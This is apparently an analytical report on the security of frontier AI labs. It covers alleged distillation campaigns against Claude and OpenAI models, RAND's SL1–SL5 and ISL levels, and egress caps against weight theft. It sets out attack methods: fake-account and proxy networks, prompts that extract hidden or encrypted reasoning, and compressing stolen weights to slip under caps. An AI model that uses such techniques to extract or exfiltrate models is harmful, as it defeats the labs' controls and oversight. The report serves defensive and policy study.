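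### What the American developers allege

In a post on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

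In the post, Anthropic gives separate grounds for each accusation. It says the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and that request metadata led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

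OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China on 12 February. According to a Reuters story in The News, the company said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. In the letter, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reports.

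On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI lab. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that almost 25,000 accounts held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The exchanges focused on software engineering and carrying out long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

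Anthropic made wider accusations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that the company named seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's operators allegedly made Claude set out its reasoning by attaching a fixed instruction to every request, and used the results to train three versions of Qwen.

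Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own. This would have exposed the customers' secrets to an American company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that the traffic included working login details for a Russian government database.

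OpenAI's report of 30 September describes a campaign to extract the reasoning that the company hides from users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and tried to get a model to reveal it in another. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but was unsure whether all of it was connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

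| Accuser and date (2026) | Accused | Alleged exchanges or requests | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | No dates given |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | No dates given |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No dates given |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
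| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Two weeks in July |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June to July |
| OpenAI, September | Unknown operators, some linked to Moonshot | 16,000 | 24 and 25 July |

The periods of the two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

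### How good the evidence is

Anthropic's February post describes the kinds of evidence it used but contains no logs or account details that outsiders could check. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot, and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". That may be true, since publishing the clues would help distillers hide them next time. But both companies have other reasons to stress the threat. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic used its announcement to argue for American export controls on AI chips.

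In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. At least one detail is wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The mistake doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's lists of models.

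The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported on the February allegations, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

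The best independent evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained Chinese models on the answers of American ones. According to GSMinfo's *Китайские модели искусственного интеллекта обучаются на ответах ChatGPT*, Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had trained smaller Qwen models on material made with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These documents show that the practice is common, but not that the companies ran networks of fake accounts.

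Nobody has published a good measure of how much the Chinese models gained from the American models' answers. That would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute, since 5,000 well-chosen answers were enough for the Shanghai researchers' experiment and millions of carelessly chosen ones might add little. Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and architectures also explain the Chinese models' progress.

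### Why a network perimeter does not help, and what might

Firewalls and access controls keep strangers out of a lab's internal systems, but a distiller signs up as a customer and collects the answers the lab sells. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or directly access stored conversations. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't help either, because a cap low enough to stop the distiller would also cut off real customers. At 1,000 tokens each, the 28.8 million answers in Anthropic's June letter would amount to roughly 115 gigabytes of text, spread over 45 days and thousands of accounts.

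To deter distillers, Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most often. But a proxy service can open accounts in countries where the lab does business, and it replaces those that the lab bans. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot allegedly used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A lab could demand a passport from everyone, but it would lose some legitimate customers. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

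A lab can also look for accounts that act together. In Anthropic's example, one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows.

A lab that looked at each account separately would often miss a distillation campaign. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is normal for a programmer. In the OpenAI case, the 16,000 requests came from over 4,000 users, or about four each. The lab therefore has to link accounts through payments, timing and wording, which means examining its customers closely. In March, Anthropic secretly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones, according to Xataka's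 *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, and withdrew the checks after a researcher's disclosure of them drew widespread criticism.

Hiding the model's reasoning removes the most useful training material, but it also stops users from checking how the model reached its answer. Distillers have found ways around it. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the student model a plausible explanation even if it isn't the one Claude followed. In early July, outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could no longer do so after the companies acknowledged their report, and OpenAI says it has closed the route that the July operators used. It still has to extend these protections to copies of its models that partners host.

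The US agencies also advise labs to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the student model learns less. This could work well because a distiller may not notice the damage until after training. But the agencies say distillers already test for such countermeasures, and the cleaning step would remove many of the bad answers. A lab that wrongly suspected an honest customer would also be selling him worse answers without telling him, which could do real harm if he relied on them for something like medical research. If the lab blocked his account instead, he could at least appeal. A lab would therefore need strong evidence before altering its answers.

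Sharing information helps labs because distillers spread their work over several companies. A payment card that raises no suspicion at Anthropic might already be linked to a user OpenAI has banned. Anthropic shares technical clues with other labs and cloud providers, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But antitrust rules mean competitors have to be careful about what they tell each other. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that Anthropic asked Congress to clarify those rules so that labs could exchange information about detecting and preventing distillation.

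These defences have not stopped distillation, but they can make it harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* describes Chinese labs as a growing group of customers for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too difficult and switched to the older Opus 4.6. A lab that keeps distillers on its older models for a few months protects the most important part of its lead.

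### Ordinary practice, or theft?

Some critics object that American labs do what they complain about. Anthropic concedes that distillation is legitimate and widely used, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The labs also trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

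The charge of hypocrisy is fair and weakens the labs' claim to sympathy, but it doesn't make fake accounts ordinary practice. Someone who distils their own model, or another company's with permission, has no need to hide who they are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' answers to build competing products, and the Chinese companies allegedly evaded regional bans as well.

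Distillation can break a company's terms without being theft of a trade secret. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and a lab can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer. The lab has a stronger case for hidden reasoning, which it encrypts and takes other steps to keep from users. "Theft" therefore fits the July campaign against OpenAI better than it fits the Shanghai researchers' 5,000 answers. The lab's loss is the same whether or not a court would punish the copying, so the loss matters more than the legal label when a lab decides how to protect itself.

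### What a lead of a few months is worth

Another objection is that a lab may gain little from guarding its weights at great expense if anyone can download a model only months behind the best ones, and if rivals can narrow the gap further by questioning the lab's model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop. Brockman said freely downloadable models were only a few months behind the best ones in cyber ability.

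A few months' lead can matter a lot when models improve quickly. In OpenAI's searches for flaws in Linux, an unreleased model in October produced more than twice as many working exploits per dollar as an older model had in July. A defender with the newer model can find and fix hundreds of flaws before most attackers could afford to look for them. If a hostile state steals that model's weights, the defenders lose their head start.

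The gap may also be wider than it looks. Comparisons usually cover publicly available models, but labs keep some of their strongest models to themselves or share them with only a few companies, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. A thief inside the lab could take one of these. Comparisons may also overstate how capable open models are, if distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

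Distillation may be one reason the gap between leading labs and their rivals is small. If so, rivals will catch up more slowly with labs that get better at stopping it, and those labs' weights will become more valuable to steal. A company that can no longer get good answers through fake accounts would have more reason to look for an insider to steal the weights.

The objection is much stronger for older models. Once a freely downloadable model can do everything dangerous that a lab's model can, an attacker gains little by stealing the lab's model, and the lab can reasonably spend less on guarding it. The lab should protect its newest weights most strictly, starting before release, when even customers can't yet question the model.

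## RAND's security levels for model weights and research know-how

A lab needs to know whom it wants to keep out before it can decide how much to spend on vetting, patching or guards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level should stop attackers in the grade with the same number. The report covers only the theft of weights, but RAND extended the scale to algorithmic insights in July 2026.

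### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades each operation rather than the organisation behind it. An intelligence service that runs a cheap, untargeted phishing campaign gets a low grade for that campaign, even if it could mount a far more capable one.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
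| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Leading state services, in a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
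| OC5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

An insider with little money or hacking skill still counts as OC3 because they already have access. RAND puts insiders and criminal gangs in the same grade because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

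Few states can afford an OC5 operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations, which is less than the upper budget limit for a single OC5 operation.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. A real theft usually combines several. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

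- Running unauthorised code (4 vectors), usually through a software flaw. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out.
- Compromising existing credentials (4), such as passwords. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by deceiving its staff with tailored messages, and talked his way past the second login check as well.
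- Undermining the access control system itself (4). The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in its devices.
- Bypassing the main security system (3), for instance by finding a poorly protected copy. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.
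- AI-specific attacks (5), which include distillation. Someone slipped a malicious component into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning toolkit, and extracted data from the machines that installed it.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks (3). The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside.
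- Unauthorised physical access (7), from planting a small device to a military takeover. The recorder behind the television at OpenAI belongs here.
- Supply chain attacks (3). Intruders reached the customer data of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor.
- Human intelligence (5), including bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants. Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia, is a case of bribery if prosecutors' account of the payments is right.

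### How RAND estimated the chances of success

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff, senior employees of AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It asked them how likely a single operation of each grade was to succeed using each attack vector. It then showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to discuss disagreements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, and RAND disregarded claims that known cases contradicted.

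Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The estimates are for an average technology company with only SL1 defences, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if getting them would take further attacks. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a state has a better than 80% chance of stealing a frontier lab's weights.

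One AI-specific attack vector is to exploit an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware on which developers build and run models. An amateur has up to a 20% chance of succeeding, and a lone professional has a 20% to 40% chance. The largest jump is from the lone professional to a criminal gang of ten, which has a 60% to 80% chance. A standard state operation is in the same range, despite having ten times the gang's people and money. A top-priority state operation has a chance of more than 80%.

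The scores are high because the stack is young and developers build it quickly. In January 2024, four critical flaws in MLflow, a machine-learning platform, became public. So did LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data, potentially including model weights, that another had left in a graphics chip's memory. A month earlier, researchers had revealed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let attackers run their own code remotely. Popular toolkits also rely on so much other software that RAND thinks they are unlikely to be secure.

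RAND uses the scores to place each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the vector it counters, so defences against flaws in the stack start at SL2. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so shielding against them starts at SL4. In RAND's table, nine vectors become feasible only at OC4 or OC5, although the text counts eight. One of them is planting a spy among job applicants, where the chance of success rises from at most 20% for a gang to more than 80% for a top-priority state operation.

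RAND's cut-off is questionable because it calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", even though such an attack can have a 20% chance of success. A lab might accept that risk from one amateur but not from fifty. RAND does warn that the combined chance of success is higher when many attackers try.

### The five security levels

Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

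| Level | Should stop | Main measures added | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor login, limited access, access logs, regular updates, commercial security products | No number given |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, with well-kept encryption keys; logs of all sensitive actions; guarded data centres; outside security reviews | No number given |
| SL3 | OC3 | Access through copy-resistant software; approval by several people; insider-threat programme; sweeps for hidden devices; simulated attacks by elite outside teams | Two |
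| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; integrity tests for employees; vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | OC5 | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; formally verified hardware; only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | Eight |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good security practice, applied without gaps. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. A lab can therefore meet SL2 without being able to stop an insider like Linwei Ding.

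At SL3, the lab reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. An engineer can instead send a request to an interface that runs the model and returns the answer without handing over the weights. RAND recommends keeping this interface simple, with as little outside code as possible, to leave fewer places for flaws.

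The experts disagreed about how many people should still have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A good interface makes restricting access less disruptive because researchers can do more of their work without being able to copy the weights.

SL4 and SL5 need more layers because states may know many zero-days. Monitoring software and a second layer of defence can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty may be able to get through both. At the most critical points, the lab therefore has to enforce its rules with specialised hardware rather than trust software or general-purpose hardware. Some of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

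### Why a lab has to defend every route

A lab can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another. Encrypting the main copy of the weights doesn't protect a training checkpoint that someone forgot to delete, and patching every server doesn't make an employee harder to bribe. RAND gives both grades of state operation a better than 80% chance of exploiting stray copies of sensitive data. Experts told RAND that even well-layered systems may give a few people in operations or legal departments emergency access to every encryption key. Some of these people know little about technology, so they are easier to deceive.

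Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the nine categories gives an attacker an independent 10% chance of getting the weights. An attacker who tries all nine has a 61% chance of success. Blocking one category completely would reduce that only to 57%, while halving the risk in every category would reduce it to 37%. Real routes overlap and few attackers would try them all, but a lab usually gains more by improving its weakest defences than by perfecting its strongest.

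RAND advises most organisations to have mature versions of one level's measures in place before investing in the next level. But it advises a lab that must move up several levels within a few years to start early on the measures that take longest, such as changing how it builds data centres.

### Extending the levels to algorithmic insights

The 2024 approach depends on keeping the weights in a few places and guarding those places. Algorithmic insights are much harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that the same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads. A thief can obtain it from any one of these, by copying the code, stealing the document or getting a developer to talk.

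Some of the most valuable insights can be stated briefly. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism, which is central to most of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Such ideas are valuable because they can save computing power. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance in language models.

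The extension lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, most of them taken from the 2024 report. Six are new:

- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- elicitation
- former employees
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives insights away

A hidden camera can photograph research know-how on a whiteboard, though it can't copy terabytes of weights. Experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

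An AI assistant can also leak information. A coding assistant with access to the whole repository may show an engineer material from a project he isn't cleared for.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five grades of attacker. A lab that protects its insights also needs a suitable security level for its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels can differ. For example, a lab might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

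| Level | Compartmentation | Other measures added |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Private AI systems for internal tests, software that detects intruders on important devices |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, opsec training |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with membership lists, code words and confidentiality agreements | Labelled documents, clean desks, limits on screen capture, no personal devices for research |
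| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Soundproofed and shielded rooms, rules for foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style clearance, no remote work, travel restrictions, on-site living quarters |

Unlike the measures for weights, which mostly restrict machines, those for insights increasingly restrict people. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a huge file, but it can't stop someone from texting an insight in two sentences. ISL4 therefore includes "canary traps", which are deliberately planted false information. If the lab gives each suspect a slightly different version, it can tell from a leaked copy whose version it was. ISL4 also requires staff to take holidays, because irregularities may surface when the person who usually hides them is away.

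At ISL4 a planted employee should be able to reach only one area of research, even if the lab never detects him. He can still steal everything in that area, as Klaus Fuchs could with the Manhattan Project's implosion research.

A lab at ISL5 would in some ways be stricter than Los Alamos. Its staff might live on site and accept limits on travel, without the free discussion that Los Alamos scientists had in return for their isolation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on working across compartments is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A lab could probably apply the ban only to a few exceptional discoveries, not to everyday research.

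The extension draws on twenty experts who took part in a workshop in May 2025, a smaller group than the 2024 report drew on. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community thought such rooms were essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that never became public, but people also tend to recommend the precautions they are used to.

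### Where the labs stand

Published estimates put the leading labs at about SL2 or SL3, but the evidence behind them is thin:

- Google DeepMind says it has implemented SL2, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post notes that the company doesn't justify the claim, but finds it credible.
- The same post guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. It is only a guess because OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it can stop.
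- *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, another post on the forum, puts most labs at SL2 to SL3 and suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.
- attacksurfaceai gives the highest estimate, describing the security of frontier AI companies in 2026 as broadly equivalent to SL3. This is a judgement about the companies as a group, so it says little about any one of them.

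Of these, only DeepMind's comes from a lab. RAND is more cautious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers might already be taking many of the measures at the lower levels.

A single rating can also hide a large difference between how well a lab protects its weights and its know-how. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) rated the two separately before RAND did, and the break-ins at OpenAI support that choice. Hacktron's attack was quick and cheap enough to be closer to OC2 than to OC3, yet it reached the shared code repository. The 2023 hacker found technical details in company-wide Slack channels, whereas a lab at ISL2 would share sensitive research only with those who need it. One successful attack doesn't disprove SL2, since a lab at that level should stop most OC2 attempts but not necessarily all of them. Still, the two break-ins make it doubtful that OpenAI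 protected its know-how at level 3 when they happened, though they provide almost no evidence about how well it protected its weights.

### How far to trust the probabilities

RAND's probabilities are expert opinions. The experts' views were fairly close on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3, but differed much more on state operations, physical break-ins, spies and side channels. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than the percentages, especially in the OC4 and OC5 columns.

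RAND has a good reason for asking experts instead of counting known cases. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would miss most of them. However, outsiders can't check what the experts know. RAND also suspects that the estimates are too low overall, because states probably have techniques that nobody else has discovered and can reuse expensive tools at little extra cost.

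Some of RAND's 2024 scores are out of date. RAND gave a criminal gang only a 20% to 40% chance of getting zero-days in large numbers, and reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a cost of $1,279 per Linux exploit. At that price, a gang with the full OC3 budget of $1 million could get nearly 800. It would need a comparable model, and these exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. Still, gangs may soon have as many zero-days as RAND expected mainly states to have. If so, the two layers of defence at SL3 may no longer be enough to stop them.

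### Whether the levels become a checklist

A company that uses security levels may start to equate security with following written rules. If a customer or regulator demands SL3, a lab has a reason to buy the cheapest product that counts towards each measure. RAND concedes that an overly prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its specific needs. It calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform, not replace, security teams' decisions.

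The benchmarks also include tests that a lab can't pass with documentation alone. At SL3, an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the lab's designs and code attacks the lab, and also tests what an insider could do. At SL4, the lab repeatedly tries to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools. These tests are more informative than a list of controls, provided the lab doesn't choose a lenient team.

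While Ding was copying files, Google had most of the relevant controls in some form, and an auditor could have ticked them off. A missing measure is therefore better evidence that a lab's security is weak than having every measure on a list is evidence that it is strong. RAND describes a similar use for its benchmarks, to find out whether an organisation consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given security level.

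### Whether any defence can stop a state

Some security practitioners think nobody can protect a file that is in use from a determined state for years. A lab can't keep its weights offline, because the servers that respond to customers have to load them. The state can have up to a thousand specialists spend years looking for a single way in. One expert told RAND that even secret government networks that were air-gapped had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

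Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker. RAND takes a position between them. It believes that off-the-shelf products and standard practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It says SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a more ambitious goal for the project turning SL5 into a technical standard, namely security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors".

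A lab can benefit from strong defences even if the sceptics are right about SL5. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A lab that stops most OC4 operations is fairly safe from such a state unless the state makes it one of its few top priorities. A leading AI lab may well be a top priority, but the state would then have fewer resources for its other targets.

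Delaying a thief also helps, because one who needs two years will get an outdated model. But a thief who uses that time to plant a spy or hidden software may be able to take the next model as soon as it is trained. The lab therefore has to keep searching for intruders already inside, which RAND requires from SL3 upwards.

More practically, sceptics worry that labs will never accept full isolation and strict limits on suppliers, and will adopt something weaker and call it SL5. RAND expects SL5 to require labs to rethink how they build data centres, and probably to get help from the national security community. Two years after RAND published the levels, even attacksurfaceai's estimate puts the labs two levels below SL5.

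## Limiting how fast model weights can leave a data centre

A thief who breaks into the machines that hold a lab's weights still has to get the weights out. A large model's weights fill a terabyte or more, as much data as 250 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Most of what the machines legitimately send out is text, which takes up little space. A lab can therefore set an egress limit, which caps outgoing data near the amount its customers need. The thief then has to copy the weights slowly, which gives the lab longer to catch him. RAND calls for egress limits enforced in hardware from SL4 upwards.

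### How much time a cap buys

The time a thief needs to copy the weights is

T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which he can compress them, and r is the rate at which data can leave unnoticed. For a model of 1 terabyte:

- At 1 gigabit a second, about the speed of a good office connection, the uncompressed weights leave in 2.2 hours.
- At 1 gigabyte a day, they take 1,000 days.
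- At 1 gigabyte a day with 16-fold compression, they take 62.5 days.

Few models would still be worth stealing after 1,000 days, but most would be after two months.

A thief can't use the whole cap on outgoing data, because customers share the connection and would complain if their answers stopped arriving. But a fixed cap has to be high enough for the lab's busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night. The lab can lower the cap when demand falls, and cap each data centre separately so that a thief who has broken into one can use only that centre's share.

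Slowing a theft helps only if the lab might detect it while it is under way. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the lab has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a theft lasting 62.5 days succeeds about 53% of the time, and one lasting 1,000 days almost never does. If p is 0.1%, the chances of success are 94% and 37%. For small values of p, doubling the daily chance of detection helps about as much as halving the rate at which data can leave.

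The rate also depends on what the lab sells. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million daily users and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. He wants a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. Their assumptions give these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
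|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are rough guesses. The thief would need about eight times as many accounts as Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign of spring 2026. Still, a cap high enough to allow video would hardly slow the thief. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that produce sound and pictures. The lab can then tightly limit the link between them, which needs to carry little more than text.

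### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers often shrink models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply. Much stronger compression usually makes a model's answers noticeably worse. But a thief can unpack the compressed copy on his own machines before running it, and repair some of the damage with further training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open Alibaba models, which normally use 16 bits per parameter. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

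| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None (original) | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None (original) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5% |

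In the main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Repairing the compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the original. Random weights that went through the same retraining scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

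The exam score probably understates the damage. The same copy also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, giving the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original.

The larger model lost much more, 22 points at about tenfold compression. It had only a twentieth as much retraining, which may explain the difference. Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that larger models compress better, and suggest that Meta's Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the unpacked weights match the originals, and did not test whether the unpacked model was still useful.

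Sixteen-fold compression is a cautious planning assumption for a frontier model, but it hasn't been established. Instead of relying on this figure, a lab can compress its own model, retrain it and measure how much capability remains. A lab that assumes no compression will almost certainly overestimate how long it would take to steal the weights.

### Three ways of hardening the weights themselves

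Attempts to make weights harder to compress have achieved little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model further while penalising the regular patterns in its weights that compression relies on. This made the model only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Even if the compressed weights were 10% larger as a result, a theft that would have taken 62.5 days would take about 69.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has also suggested changing the weights repeatedly while a slow theft is under way. Developers can alter many of a model's numbers together without affecting its answers, so pieces copied on different days would no longer fit together. But a thief can convert the pieces back to a standard form. Brown and colleagues recovered a working layer this way with little computing, though reassembling a whole model seemed much harder. The defence might make theft somewhat harder, but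 relying on it would be risky.

Researchers had most success with a forensic watermark, a hidden label that records when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use. Computing a 128-bit label for one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it. Strong compression also changes the weights far more than a short round of training does, so a thief who compresses the weights before moving them might destroy the label.

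A lab can use a watermark to identify which server leaked its weights if it can examine the stolen copy, but the watermark can't prevent the theft. The lab could examine the copy if the thief published the weights, but not if an intelligence service used them privately.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

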